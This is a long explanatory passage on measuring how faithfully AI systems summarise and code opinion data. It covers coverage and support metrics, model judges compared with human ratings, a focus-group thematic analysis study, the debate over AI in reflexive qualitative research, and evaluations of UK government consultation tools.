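Keeping only the best passage brings back the rule that one supporting review is enough, so "Staff oppose the return" and "Staff support the return" can both get full marks. Malon's measure, opinion prevalence, replaces the maximum with an average. For a single sentence *y* and *m* reviews it is

(1/*m*) Σ *C*(*xᵢ*, *y*)

where *C* is 1 if review *xᵢ* implies the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. The two office sentences now score 0.60 (24 of 40 comments) and 0.25 (10 of 40). For a whole summary, the measure averages over the sentences and gives no credit for repeating a point or stating the obvious, such as that a shoe is a shoe.

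This still doesn't check quantity words. Each employee reports only their own view, so no single comment implies "Most staff oppose the return". A strict checker would reject that sentence for all 40 comments. A lenient one might accept it for 24 of them, but it might also accept "A few staff oppose the return" for the same 24. To test "most", software has to count the comments that oppose the return and compare the total with the word.

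A high prevalence score isn't always desirable either. The sentence about disabled access would score 0.075 and lower the average of any summary that included it. Choosing summaries by this measure would therefore favor those that leave out minority views.

Broad claims can also be harder to check than specific ones. Mujahid's team found that most checkers gave lower scores to general statements about court judgments and stories, where the evidence is scattered. Many checkers gave general statements about computer science papers higher scores, perhaps because several papers made the same point. Survey answers also often repeat one another, so support for a popular view is easy to find.

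### Scoring the office summary claim by claim

A more detailed method measures support by splitting the summary into separate claims and checking each one. Coverage works in the other direction, starting from a list of the *n* opinions in the source. *What Are They Talking About?* (2025), which tests summaries of online discussions, defines it as

coverage = (1/*n*) Σ *ψ*(*cᵢ*)

where *ψ* is 1 if a reader could infer opinion *cᵢ* from the summary and 0 otherwise.

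Two of the office summary's three claims fail. "Staff oppose the return" presents a majority view as the view of all staff, and the travel subsidy is a conclusion the summary added. The claim about commuting cost passes if the checker reads it as the opponents' most common reason, which makes the support score one in three. The comments contain three views (opposition to the return, approval of it, and concern about disabled access), and the summary includes only opposition, so the coverage score is also one in three.

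| Version | Support | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The model's three sentences | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Only "Commuting cost is the main reason" | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 at best |
| The faithful version | all | 3 of 3 |

Deleting the two faulty sentences raises support to 100% but makes the summary worse, because readers are no longer told what commuting cost is a reason for. Coverage stays at one in three only if they guess the missing information. A company could advertise a 100% support score for summaries with the same flaw.

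The support figure also depends on how strict the checker is. A lenient checker would pass the first claim as well, while a very strict one would pass none, because the most common reason isn't necessarily the main one. The same happens with real data. In the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, quotations fully supported 62.4% of GPT-5.4 mini's claims, but 99.5% passed under a lenient standard. Longer claims did worse under the strict standard, with 51.5% of those of 35 words or more fully supported, compared with 77.2% of those under 25 words. A long sentence usually makes several points, so splitting it into separate claims changes the score.

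This kind of check mostly misses problems with tone. The summary that mentioned a father's murder without conveying what it meant to his child would pass, because the murder happened.

### Asking a language model for a mark

A model judge reads the source and the summary, then scores the summary by following written instructions. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) used a coverage scale from 1 (none of the main arguments) to 5 (all of them) in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*. The instructions can be specific to opinions. Aghaebe and colleagues had their judge score coverage separately from whether the summary kept each opinion's stance, and their instructions also mention how common the summary makes an opinion seem.

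Ri and colleagues tested judges and older methods on political articles from the left and the right. People marked the most important passages, and the researchers built 370 summaries with known numbers of genuine points and false ones, some of them reversed, so they knew each summary's true coverage and support. The table shows how closely each method's scores followed these true values, and how often it picked the better of two summaries of the same article.

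| Method | Coverage: correlation | Coverage: picked the better one | Support: correlation | Support: picked the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge (Mistral 7B) | 0.71 | 74% | 0.71 | 54% |
| BERTScore | 0.53 | 82% | 0.37 | 66% |
| ROUGE | 0.47 | 78% | 0.33 | 71% |
| AlignScore | 0.26 | 50% | 0.65 | 77% |
| SummaC | 0.03 | 49% | −0.02 | 32% |

The judge had the highest correlations, but it was only slightly better than chance at picking the better-supported of two summaries, perhaps because it often gives both the same mark on a five-point scale. SummaC, the best method on product reviews, did not work here. A method that works on one kind of opinion may not work on another, so an organisation would need to test it on its own material.

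### Missing content leaves nothing to check

An AI judge can compare a false sentence with the source, but an omission leaves no sentence to compare. To measure how much this difference matters, Fox's team took notes based on medical consultations, removed one fact from some, and added or altered one fact in others. They then gave the flawed and correct versions of each note to eight variants of a judge, all using the same GPT model.

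When a fact had been added or altered, the judges scored the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time, counting each tie as half. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is guessing. Asking the judge whether anything important was missing made it more likely to flag a note, but not much more accurate. With yes-or-no answers, it flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete ones. Two of the designs showed a similar gap when rerun with a Gemini model.

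The judge did better when it had something definite to look for. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note. This caught 24.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt describing the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods missed most omissions, but human reviewers may not do much better. An earlier study they cite found that physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions in AI-drafted messages to patients, and a similar share of the factual errors.

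Models also disagree about which missing facts matter. When two models graded the same details by importance, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.18, while two graders using a written guide reached 0.66. A planning consultation would need its own guide, because a planner can't use a doctor's idea of a critical fact to decide which objections to keep.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, try to detect an omission by changing the source. Suppose a meeting transcript says that three quarters of schools did well. The method changes this to two thirds and calculates how much less likely a language model would be to write the existing summary:

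Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X′*)

Here *X* is the original transcript, *X′* is the altered one, and ℓ is the average log-probability of the words in summary *S*. Replacing *X* with *X′* should make a summary much less likely if it mentions the three quarters, but should hardly change its likelihood if it doesn't.

The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, identical except that one of each pair left out a chosen fact. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 with four models, against 0.64 for the best method that only compared texts. But the summaries also became less likely when the researchers reworded the fact without changing its meaning. After they adjusted for this, the scores fell to about 0.6. Opinions would be harder still, because if 24 people make the same complaint, altering one of their comments leaves 23 others to support the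 summary.

### High marks for incomplete summaries

Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Spot the BlindSpots*, show that summaries can score highly with a model judge and still leave out information. They had 20 models summarise 2,500 calls to customer service centres, and the judge gave the summaries an average of 4.64 out of 5. They also had GPT-4o label the calls and the summaries by topic, sentiment, urgency and other features. On average, the summaries kept 81% of the labels found in a call, but only 54% of the labels for types of specific detail, such as case numbers and callback numbers.

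Next, the researchers wrote a prompt that warned against the most common omissions and tried it on nine models. For all nine, coverage rose, by 3.6 percentage points on average, but the judge's score fell. Most of the new summaries were longer, so the judge may have preferred short ones. Still, anyone relying on the judge's score would have chosen the original prompt, which left more out.

The same study has a formula for shifts in proportion and tone, called the fidelity gap:

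gap = ½ Σ |*P*(*c*) − *Q*(*c*)|

*P*(*c*) is the share of the source with label *c*, and *Q*(*c*) is the share of the summary with that label. In the office comments, 60% oppose the return, 25% support it, 7.5% report access problems and 7.5% are off topic. Two of the summary's three claims are about opposition, and the third is a recommendation that doesn't appear in the comments. The gap between *P* and *Q* is 0.40.

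The faithful version makes five claims, two about opponents and one about each of the other groups. Its gap is 0.25, better but still far from the perfect score of 0. The formula measures how much space each group gets and doesn't account for the numbers in the sentences, so it penalises the faithful version for giving three people a whole sentence, even though that sentence gives their number. The measure makes more sense for sentiment, which summaries seldom quantify. It showed that the models consistently gave too much space to negative remarks.

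### Model judges against 4,500 human ratings

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports the largest comparison with human ratings. The researchers held out 900 of the 4,500 human ratings and gave general-purpose language models the same questions, opinions, summaries and instructions. Without worked examples, no model's ratings correlated above 0.4 with the human ratings on any criterion. Five worked examples raised GPT-5's correlation to 0.42 on representativeness, but its correlation on informativeness was only 0.12.

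DeliberationJudge, the small scoring model the researchers trained on the other 3,600 ratings, reached an overall correlation of about 0.48. The best general model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20. DeliberationJudge took 0.03 seconds per rating, while most of the general models took more than eight.

DeliberationJudge's advantage didn't carry over to new subjects. On questions about phones in schools and flexible working, its correlations ranged from 0.05 for informativeness to 0.23 for suitability for policymaking. Perhaps it had partly learned how people tend to rate summaries on each of the ten original topics. Only 100 people rated summaries for each new question, so the figures are uncertain. Still, an organisation consulting on a new subject should expect correlations closer to these than to 0.48.

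Averages over many ratings may be more reliable than single scores. DeliberationJudge's ranking of five summarising models on representativeness had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking. With only five models, though, a random ranking would do at least that well about one time in six.

### How well could any judge do?

The correlation of 0.48 may be close to the maximum possible, because only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary. Two people who oppose tariffs for the same reason might give the same summary a 3 and a 5 because one rates more harshly or cares more about a missing detail. The judge gets only a short written opinion from each person, so it can't predict this difference.

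If *R* is the share of the variation in ratings that anyone could predict from the texts, even a perfect judge can't exceed

maximum correlation = √*R*

If *R* were 0.25, the limit would be 0.50 and DeliberationJudge would already be close to it. An *R* of 0.64 would put the limit at 0.80, leaving a lot of room for improvement. Nobody can tell which value is closer, because no second person rated the same combination. Researchers could estimate *R* by having several people judge how well the same summary reflects the same opinion. If *R* is 0.25 for single ratings, averaging five of them would raise the limit from 0.50 to 0.79.

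The limit doesn't fully explain the general models' lower scores, however. DeliberationJudge scored higher against the same ratings, so the ratings contain a predictable pattern that the general models didn't capture, though it may only be how people rate certain topics.

People agree more when the task leaves less to personal judgement. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), three students scored 240 items for coverage, and their scores had correlations of 0.72 to 0.78 with one another. A model judge's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the students' average. An average is easier to match than one individual's scores, so a fourth student as consistent as the other three would be expected to reach about 0.83. The model therefore fell further short of a person than the students' correlations with one another suggest.

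On narrow yes-or-no questions, an AI judge can do better than people. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) tested this on 522 support cases, with questions about whether the summary covered the customer's issue, recorded what the company's representative had promised, and was true to the conversation. A judge based on GPT-4o matched an expert's answers better than ordinary human checkers did on almost every measure, even though the checkers went through each case three times and took a majority vote.

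Marking the exact words that are wrong is much harder. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), the F1 score for agreement between two people was only 0.34 on the more generous of two measures. GPT-4o's score against one of them was 0.19, and it marked 258 errors compared with that person's 176.

### Ratings of patients' stories

The most encouraging result for opinion data comes from *Topic-Aware Summarization of Lived Health Care Experiences* (2026). The researchers used 50 recorded stories in which African American patients, caregivers and health workers described their experiences. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters summarised each story by topic, then combined those summaries into one for each of 26 topics. GPT-4 Turbo rated the results from 1 to 5 and found them accurate, comprehensive and free of invention. Two experts rated the summaries for four of the topics, and their agreement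 with GPT-4 Turbo was moderate to high:

| Quality | Agreement with the experts (Bennett's S) |
|---|---|
| Absence of invented content | 0.97 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.91 |
| Usefulness | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 0.65 |

Bennett's S is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected if raters chose their marks at random. The version in this study gives large disagreements extra weight:

*S* = 1 − *D*/0.25

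where *D* is the average squared difference between two raters' marks, after dividing each difference by 4, the largest possible. With only four topics, a single one-point disagreement lowers *S* by about 0.06. The 0.97 therefore means that GPT-4 Turbo agreed with one expert on all four topics and differed from the other by one point on one topic.

These figures don't contradict the low correlations in the deliberation study, because the two statistics measure different things. A judge might give 20 summaries full marks, while an expert gives full marks to 19 and a 2 to the last, which is badly wrong. *S* would be 0.89, although the judge missed the only bad summary. A correlation couldn't be calculated, because the judge's marks never vary. High agreement on mostly good summaries is reassuring about those summaries, but it is little evidence of whether the judge would notice a bad one.

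GPT-4 Turbo also had no access to the transcripts. It compared each topic summary with the summaries of individual stories, so it could not detect anything lost or distorted in the first step. The experts' written comments identified two faults that don't show up in the ratings. In one story, the transcription software had turned "30 pills" into "30 kilos", so the patient appeared to take 30 kilos of medication a day. The caregiving summary stated that "many participants" had stressed compassion and patience, when only one person had.

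## Do AI and human analysts reach the same findings?

Most checks of AI analysis treat one person's judgement as the right answer. But two analysts who read the same transcript separately usually mark different passages, so a model's disagreements with a person are hard to interpret unless they are compared with the disagreements between people. The fairest tests have models and human analysts work independently on the same material, then judge all the results by the same standard.

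### One focus group, five analyses

Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026) ran such a test at the University of Southampton, described in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*. In July 2025, seven people with experience of long-term health conditions spent about two hours discussing a proposed AI tool for recommending physical activity. That October, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT (a set of prompts that takes ChatGPT through the steps of a qualitative analysis) each analysed the 12,172-word transcript. Two researchers from the university also analysed it, without seeing the models' results or knowing the background to the study. A panel of three other researchers supplied the standard for comparison.

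For the deductive part, the panel read the transcript and wrote ten codes, such as "care fragmentation" and "privacy and data concerns". Everyone then decided whether each code applied to each of 124 passages, making 1,240 yes-or-no decisions each.

| Analyst | Agreement with the panel | Share of the panel's labels found | Cohen's kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human analyst 1 | 91.7% | 28% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
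| Human analyst 2 | 93.8% | 41% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 93.5% | 27% | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 93.8% | 31% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| QualiGPT | 93.3% | 33% | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The AI systems averaged 93.5% agreement and the people 92.7%. Both groups had an average kappa of 0.34. Despite this high agreement, the people found only 34% of the panel's labels on average, and the AI systems found 30%.

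### How 93% agreement can hide most of the misses

These figures are compatible because the codes were rare. The panel said yes in only 7.8% of its decisions, or about 97 times out of 1,240. Take a model that finds 30% of those 97 and is right about 98% of the remaining 1,143:

| | Panel: code applies | Panel: code doesn't apply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: code applies | 29 | 23 | 52 |
| Model: code doesn't apply | 68 | 1,120 | 1,188 |
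| Total | 97 | 1,143 | 1,240 |

The two agree on 1,149 decisions (92.7%), but in 1,120 of these neither applied a label. An analyst who applied no labels at all would agree with the panel on 1,143 decisions (92.2%), more than human analyst 1 did.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance, if each coder kept the same number of labels but scattered them at random:

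κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the panel's 97 labels and the model's 52 were placed at random, there would be about 4 shared labels and 1,095 shared blanks, or 1,099 agreements. The model and the panel agree 1,149 times, which is 50 more than chance. Perfect agreement would be 141 more than chance, so the model's kappa is 50/141, or 0.35, compared with 0 for the blank sheet.

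The F1 score ignores the shared blanks altogether. The model's precision is 56% (29 of its 52 labels are right) and its recall is 30% (it found 29 of the panel's 97):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.39

The blank sheet also scores 0 here. Both results for a model with these error rates are close to the scores Hill's team published.

Hill and colleagues formally compared the models with the analysts using another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement without lowering scores when codes are rare. They decided beforehand that a model would count as no worse than the analysts if its AC1 was at most 0.03 below theirs. All three models met this standard, and ChatGPT-5 and Claude scored significantly higher than the analysts.

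This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a coder who did no work would also fall inside the margin. AC1 puts chance agreement at 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of decisions in which the two coders said yes. For the blank sheet, *q* is 3.9% and AC1 is 0.92, the same as the human average. ChatGPT-5 scored higher than the human analysts on AC1 despite finding the smallest share of the panel's labels, because it also added few labels that the panel hadn't. Kappa and F1 suggest only that the models came about as close to the panel as the two analysts did, and that neither the models nor the analysts came very close.

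That doesn't mean the blinded analysts were careless, since the panel members had written the codes and knew the project. One panel member coded the transcript and another reviewed that coding rather than starting afresh. They agreed on 99.0% of decisions (kappa 0.93), but a reviewer who can see a colleague's label has a reason to accept it. The blinded analysts' kappas of 0.25 and 0.42 better indicate how much people agree when they code a conversation like this one independently.

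### Similar averages, different findings

Two analysts can each find a third of the panel's labels but differ in which ones they find. For the code on human and AI interactions in healthcare, the models' average kappa was 0.50 and the human analysts' was 0.11. For the code on patients' involvement in designing the tool, the models averaged 0.02 and the human analysts 0.15. Each code applied to only about ten passages, so the figures for single codes are uncertain, but they show how analysts with equal overall averages can do better on different codes.

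The inductive part shows the same pattern. Everyone developed their own codes, and Hill's team scored how well each analysis matched the panel's 14 codes, from 1 (poor) to 5 (high). ChatGPT-5 averaged 4.07, the same as the better human analyst. Claude averaged 3.64, the same as the other human analyst, and QualiGPT averaged 3.93. Only ChatGPT-5 passed the test for scoring no more than half a point below the human analysts. With only 14 scores per analyst, the test had little power, so failing it doesn't establish that Claude and QualiGPT were worse.

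The AI systems' worst misses were more complete than the human analysts'. Claude scored 1 for the continuity and fragmentation of care, so an organisation that used only Claude would have learned little about fragmented care. QualiGPT scored 1 for harm from generic advice, while neither analyst scored below 2 on anything. But all three systems scored 5 for the need for flexibility and both analysts scored 3, so an organisation that used only the two analysts might have underrated it.

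### When an experience becomes a requirement

Hill's team also compared the wording of the codes. One participant asked about the proposed tool, "For fluctuating conditions, can it change like that?" The models tended to code this question as a design requirement, such as "need for flexible, adaptive programs". Only one of the two human analysts gave the question a code of its own.

When participants described care that ignored their circumstances, the human analysts wrote codes such as "patients as individuals" and "personable approach". The models more often treated the problem as a fault in the system, linking bad experiences to outdated systems, training and guidance. They also mentioned AI in codes for passages that had little to do with it.

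The setting encouraged some of this. The group had met to give feedback on a tool, so a question about what the tool could do was partly about its design, and a team building it might prefer the models' version. Hill and colleagues note that a focus on systems can be an advantage in policy research. But a developer can learn from a requirement what to build without learning what it's like to have an illness that changes from day to day. Rewriting a question as a requirement can also add a conclusion, because someone who asks whether a programme can adapt hasn't said that it must.

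### What the 1.2% and 12.4% error rates count

Hill's team checked all 168 passages that the AI systems cited in support of their inductive codes. These checks produced the two focus-group error rates mentioned earlier, which count different things:

| Fault | Passages out of 168 | Strict rate (1.2%) | Comprehensive rate (12.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage missing from the transcript, or no support for the code | 2 | counted | counted |
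| Facilitator's words coded as data | 14 | not counted | counted |
| Passage only partly matches or supports the code | 5 | not counted | counted |

Each rate is the average of the three systems' rates. Both passages in the top row came from QualiGPT. Two-thirds of the faults were facilitators' remarks, although the transcript clearly labelled the facilitators and the instructions excluded their words. Software could remove those remarks beforehand, but the answers may then lose their context.

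The team didn't run the same check on the two human analysts, so it's unknown how 12.4% compares with a person's rate. The study also used only one transcript, about AI in healthcare, a subject that will have appeared many times in models' training data. Hill and colleagues expect models to do worse on subjects that are more emotional or specific to one culture.

### The Australian climate survey

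Other studies report near-perfect agreement. Lee, Kirkland and colleagues (2025), in *A thematic analysis of what Australians state would change their minds*, used GPT-4o to code 4,857 answers to a survey question about what might change people's opinions on climate change. Two researchers first drew up six themes from a sample of the answers: nothing, evidence and information, trusted sources, action, unsure, and a category for off-topic replies. The researchers and GPT-4o then each coded 400 answers. For the five substantive themes, the model's agreement with each researcher, measured by AC1, was between 0.86 and 0.98. The model coded the remaining answers in a few hours, for less than one US cent per answer.

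AC1 can overstate how well a coder performs, so these results should also be compared with the score for assigning no themes at all. The table uses the share of answers in the full survey to which GPT-4o assigned each theme. The kappas for the climate themes are estimates that assume the same shares in the 400 test answers.

| Code | How common | Agreement between AI and people | Agreement from a blank sheet | Kappa |
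|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus group, average of ten codes | 8% | 93.5% | 92% | 0.34 |
| Climate: evidence and information | about 35% | 93% | about 65% | about 0.85 |
| Climate: action | about 20% | 90–91% | about 80% | about 0.7 |
| Climate: unsure | about 8% | 98–99% | about 92% | about 0.9 |

The focus-group systems and GPT-4o on the code "evidence and information" have almost the same percentage agreement, but their results differ greatly after subtracting the agreement that a blank coding sheet would get. How informative a percentage is therefore depends on how common the code is.

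Rarity doesn't explain why GPT-4o did so much better on the survey, though. "Unsure" was about as rare there as the average code in the focus group, and the model still found it reliably. People who are unsure usually write that they are. They were also answering one direct question, usually about a single point. In a focus group, someone may show expertise about their own illness without mentioning expertise, and the meaning of a remark can depend on what another person said a minute earlier. The two human coders in the climate study agreed on 97% to 99% of decisions, which also suggests that the task was easy.

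The test made the coders look slightly better than they were, because the researchers had used 322 of the 400 answers to develop the themes and only 78 were new to them. GPT-4o also agreed with the two people less often than they agreed with each other. This was clearest on "action", where the two people agreed on 99% of answers and the model agreed with them on 90% or 91%. For example, GPT-4o gave that label to an answer saying that everyone should be mindful of what they buy, although the answer didn't mention what would change the respondent's mind.

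That mistake could affect the findings. Lee and colleagues report that action would sway 28.1% of the people most alarmed about climate change but only 5.6% of those who dismiss it. If alarmed people more often wrote general appeals to behave better, some of that gap comes from the model's coding error. As in the study of Rohingya interviews, agreement across the whole sample can't rule this out.

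### Which tasks suit a model?

A fixed list of codes doesn't guarantee that AI tools will agree with human coders. In *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Tools With Human Coding*, Hutchinson, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-4 and four older tools on Australian news items and tweets about Covid-19 measures, using only three labels (positive, neutral and negative). No tool reached a kappa of 0.5 with the human coders on any label. The coders had to infer each writer's attitude to the measure rather than judge the tone, so an angry tweet about people who refuse vaccines counted as positive towards vaccination.

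ChatGPT-4 did better on the more open task of naming themes. Hutchinson and colleagues rated 13 of its 20 outputs as proficient and the other seven as partly proficient. But a model can name reasonable themes even if it misread many of the tweets and a count based on its labels would be wrong. For example, vaccine effectiveness is a reasonable theme for tweets about vaccines, whichever side most of the writers took.

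*Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* (Gierbolini-Rivera, Franco Silva and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies published in 2024 and 2025. In a study of Japanese interviews, ChatGPT-4 matched human analysts on more than 80% of descriptive themes but only about 30% of themes that depended on cultural nuance. The review's abstract presents this drop as a general pattern, although the 30% comes from that study alone. Another study found that ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard matched 71% of human themes in inductive analysis but only 50% to 58% in deductive analysis. Most of the evidence concerns older versions of ChatGPT.

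The review also reports some very high agreement rates that need careful interpretation. ChatGPT-3.5 agreed with people more than 94% of the time on whether Reddit posts described side effects, and more than 99% of the time on whether they described serious ones. Serious side effects are necessarily rarer than side effects in general, so a method that always answered "no" would also have scored higher on them.

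### Does a correct reading exist?

Kappa and F1 both need an answer key. Hill's panel supplied one, which the researchers acknowledge was an interpretation, not an objective truth. They also based their coding rules on Braun and Clarke's reflexive thematic analysis. The scoring assumes that coding can be accurate, but Braun and Clarke "reject the notion that coding can ever be accurate" in a 2023 article that Glessmer (2026) quotes in a blog post.

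In reflexive analysis, the researcher's background and assumptions are part of the method. A nurse and a sociologist may notice different things in the same interview, and each should examine how their own position shaped what they noticed. If they develop different themes, neither has made an error, so a high kappa isn't a sign of quality.

In December 2025, Jowsey, Braun and colleagues published *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* on behalf of 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries. They argue that reflexive analysis requires "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher", and that a model can't be one. They also object on grounds of social and environmental justice, including the harm to workers who filter toxic content for AI companies.

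The statement's scope is disputed. Its title mentions only reflexive research, but De Paoli points to the line "Qualitative research should remain a distinctly human practice", which would cover far more. If the statement covers only reflexive research, it doesn't apply to a council that wants to know how many residents mentioned parking.

### The replies

Several researchers have published replies, and most accept part of the argument. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the concerns about meaning, bias and environmental damage but doesn't think they justify rejecting every use, and would separate AI-led from human-led analysis. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, argue that a model can legitimately support reflexive work, much as software for organising codes already does, if the researcher stays firmly in control.

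In *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer object to treating generative AI as one method, because many models are open and researchers can configure them for their own purposes. The three also consider models' attention to context a good fit for qualitative work. Their argument answers some of the practical objections better than the central one, which is that a model has no life experience to reflect on, even if a university configures it.

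The sharpest reply came from Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*. Goh has a financial interest, because he runs a company that sells AI analysis to qualitative researchers. His best example is a study of 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's discussions, in which AI agreed with experts 96% of the time. The study also shows that a model can prompt reflection in people without being able to reflect itself. In one disagreement, the AI had accepted a child's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, while the researchers had dismissed it, and the conflict made them reconsider what counts as reasoning.

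The 96% agreement is weaker support for Goh's case. It means little unless we know how common the codes were, and the signatories don't regard agreement as a test of reflexive work. A reader made the second point in the comments below the article.

De Paoli proposes asking instead whether a model's results are close enough to a human analyst's, an idea borrowed from Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. He tried to answer this question using data from the study of parents with borderline personality traits. When Copilot analyzed the same data, it invented most of its quotations and produced no themes for the study's 21 practitioners. When De Paoli had GPT-4o work in stages, it produced eight themes for the parents and six for the practitioners.

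De Paoli matched these to nine of the original paper's 11 main themes. The two unmatched themes were the impact of trauma and the value of contact with people who had been through the same thing, though trauma appeared when he analysed both groups together. The original paper printed 60 quotations, 20 of which were also among the model's 273.

Whether this is close enough depends on who matches the themes. De Paoli did it alone, mostly from the themes' names. He paired "lack of insight", an original theme about parents, with "professional support challenges", which is mainly about difficulties in the practitioners' work. Another reader might reject that pair. Comparing two interpretations requires further interpretation, so De Paoli's question still has the problem that Braun and Clarke describe.

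### What can be wrong under any theory

Even researchers who reject the idea of a single correct reading recognise errors. In *Reflecting on LLM Support in Reflexive Thematic Analysis*, Vikan, Aryan and colleagues (2025) follow Braun and Clarke in holding that there is no single right result. They gave Mistral 7B, a small model that could run offline, an interview with an operating-room nurse that they had already analysed. They found some of the model's themes, such as "shared decision processes", useful for discussion.

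But they counted some of what the model wrote as error, not as one more perspective. The model invented quotations and supplied page and line numbers for them. One summary presented placing patients on their side as crucial for reducing pain, but the nurse had mentioned it while describing how the team communicates. The model also took an ironic remark literally. These errors reflect a weak model, but they would count as errors in anyone's analysis.

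The question from Hill's focus group, "For fluctuating conditions, can it change like that?", shows where the line falls. A report might contain any of these sentences about it:

| Sentence in the report | Can the transcript settle it? |
|---|---|
| The question expresses the strain of living with an unpredictable illness. | No, this is one possible reading |
| The question points to a need for adjustable exercise programmes. | No, this is another |
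| A participant said, "The programme must adapt to my condition." | Yes, false if those words aren't there |
| A facilitator asked whether the tool could adapt. | Yes, false because a participant asked |
| Most participants asked whether the tool could adapt. | Yes, false unless at least four of the seven did |

Irony falls between the two groups. Recognising it takes interpretation, and people sometimes disagree about whether a remark was a joke. Still, the surrounding conversation can rule out the literal meaning, even when several other readings remain possible.

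Kappa and F1 don't distinguish errors from reasonable differences in judgment. In the worked example, the model missed 68 of the panel's labels. Some of those may be oversights that the model's makers should fix, and others may be passages that a sensible person could leave unlabelled. A panel could separate the two by reviewing the disagreements and marking those where the passage rules out one side's decision. It could do the same for the human analysts, without knowing who made each decision. Hill's team published the models' outputs, so other researchers could start with those.

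## How well have government consultation tools done?

Hill's analysts coded their transcript without seeing the models' results, which is a fair but slow test. Officials testing AI tools on live consultations have mostly used a quicker method, in which reviewers see the tool's labels and correct mistakes. This has let them check tens of thousands of real answers, but makes the results harder to interpret.

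Two British tools now have detailed public evaluations. Consult, from the Incubator for AI, is meant for all of central government. The Department for Transport developed its own tool with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Both tools draft a list of themes, let officials edit it, and then match every answer to the edited list. The published scores mostly measure how well the tools match answers to themes.

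### Consult on three live consultations

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first live test of Consult, on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The consultation drew about 2,000 responses to six open questions. Four officials edited Consult's themes, and six reviewers then divided up the answers and checked the labels.

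The Incubator for AI later tested Consult on the Independent Water Commission's call for evidence about the water industry in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* and the Incubator's *Insights* report the results. The Incubator's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes the largest test, which covered a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on health and disability benefits, with 125 reviewers and 17 questions.

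| Consultation | Labels left unchanged | F1, Consult and reviewers | F1, between reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures (March 2025) | 60% of responses | 0.76 | not measured |
| Water industry (April 2025) | 64% and 69% | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits (August 2025) | 73% | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The water test has two figures because two groups of reviewers checked the labels separately. The rising scores don't show that Consult improved, because the topics, questions and reviewers all changed.

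An earlier test had a less favourable result. According to DSIT, GPT-4o and two policy advisers each labelled 600 answers from a past consultation, and a senior adviser decided which themes were correct. GPT-4o's themes exactly matched the senior adviser's 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two policy advisers. However, the policy advisers matched each other only 62% of the time, and skipped answers or misplaced labels in about 2.4% of cases.

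### Reviewers saw Consult's labels first

In the live tests, reviewers saw each answer with Consult's themes beside it and used tick boxes to change them. People tend to stay close to a suggestion they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Reviewers may accept a suggested theme they would never have thought of themselves, and if they are working quickly, they may not notice that another is missing. Half of the reviews took 23 seconds or less in the Scottish test, and 19 seconds or less in the benefits test.

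The design also favours Consult in the comparison with human reviewers. Suppose two reviewers start from Consult's labels for the same 100 answers, and each changes 30 at random, never in the same way. Consult agrees with each reviewer on 70 answers, but the reviewers agree with each other only on the answers neither changed, which is about 49 (0.7 × 0.7 × 100). Consult therefore gets the higher agreement score whether the changes corrected errors or introduced them.

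In the water results, the UK government reports that Consult agreed with one or both groups of reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. But Consult had two chances to find a match, and each group had only one. A fair comparison sets the 55% against Consult's agreement with each group separately, which was 64% and 69%.

Those percentages also imply that both groups left Consult's labels alone for about half of the responses (64 + 69 − 83 = 50). Since the groups agreed on 55%, they must have made the same correction to about 5%, and Consult probably got those wrong. For another third of responses, one group changed the labels and the other didn't, so either Consult or the group that changed them could have been right.

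In the benefits test, the two F1 scores come from different phases. The score of 0.71 between reviewers is based on 17,000 answers that two people each checked. Consult's score of 0.82 comes from a later phase, in which one person checked each of 70,738 answers. Between the phases, policy experts commented on the themes, so the list of themes may have changed too.

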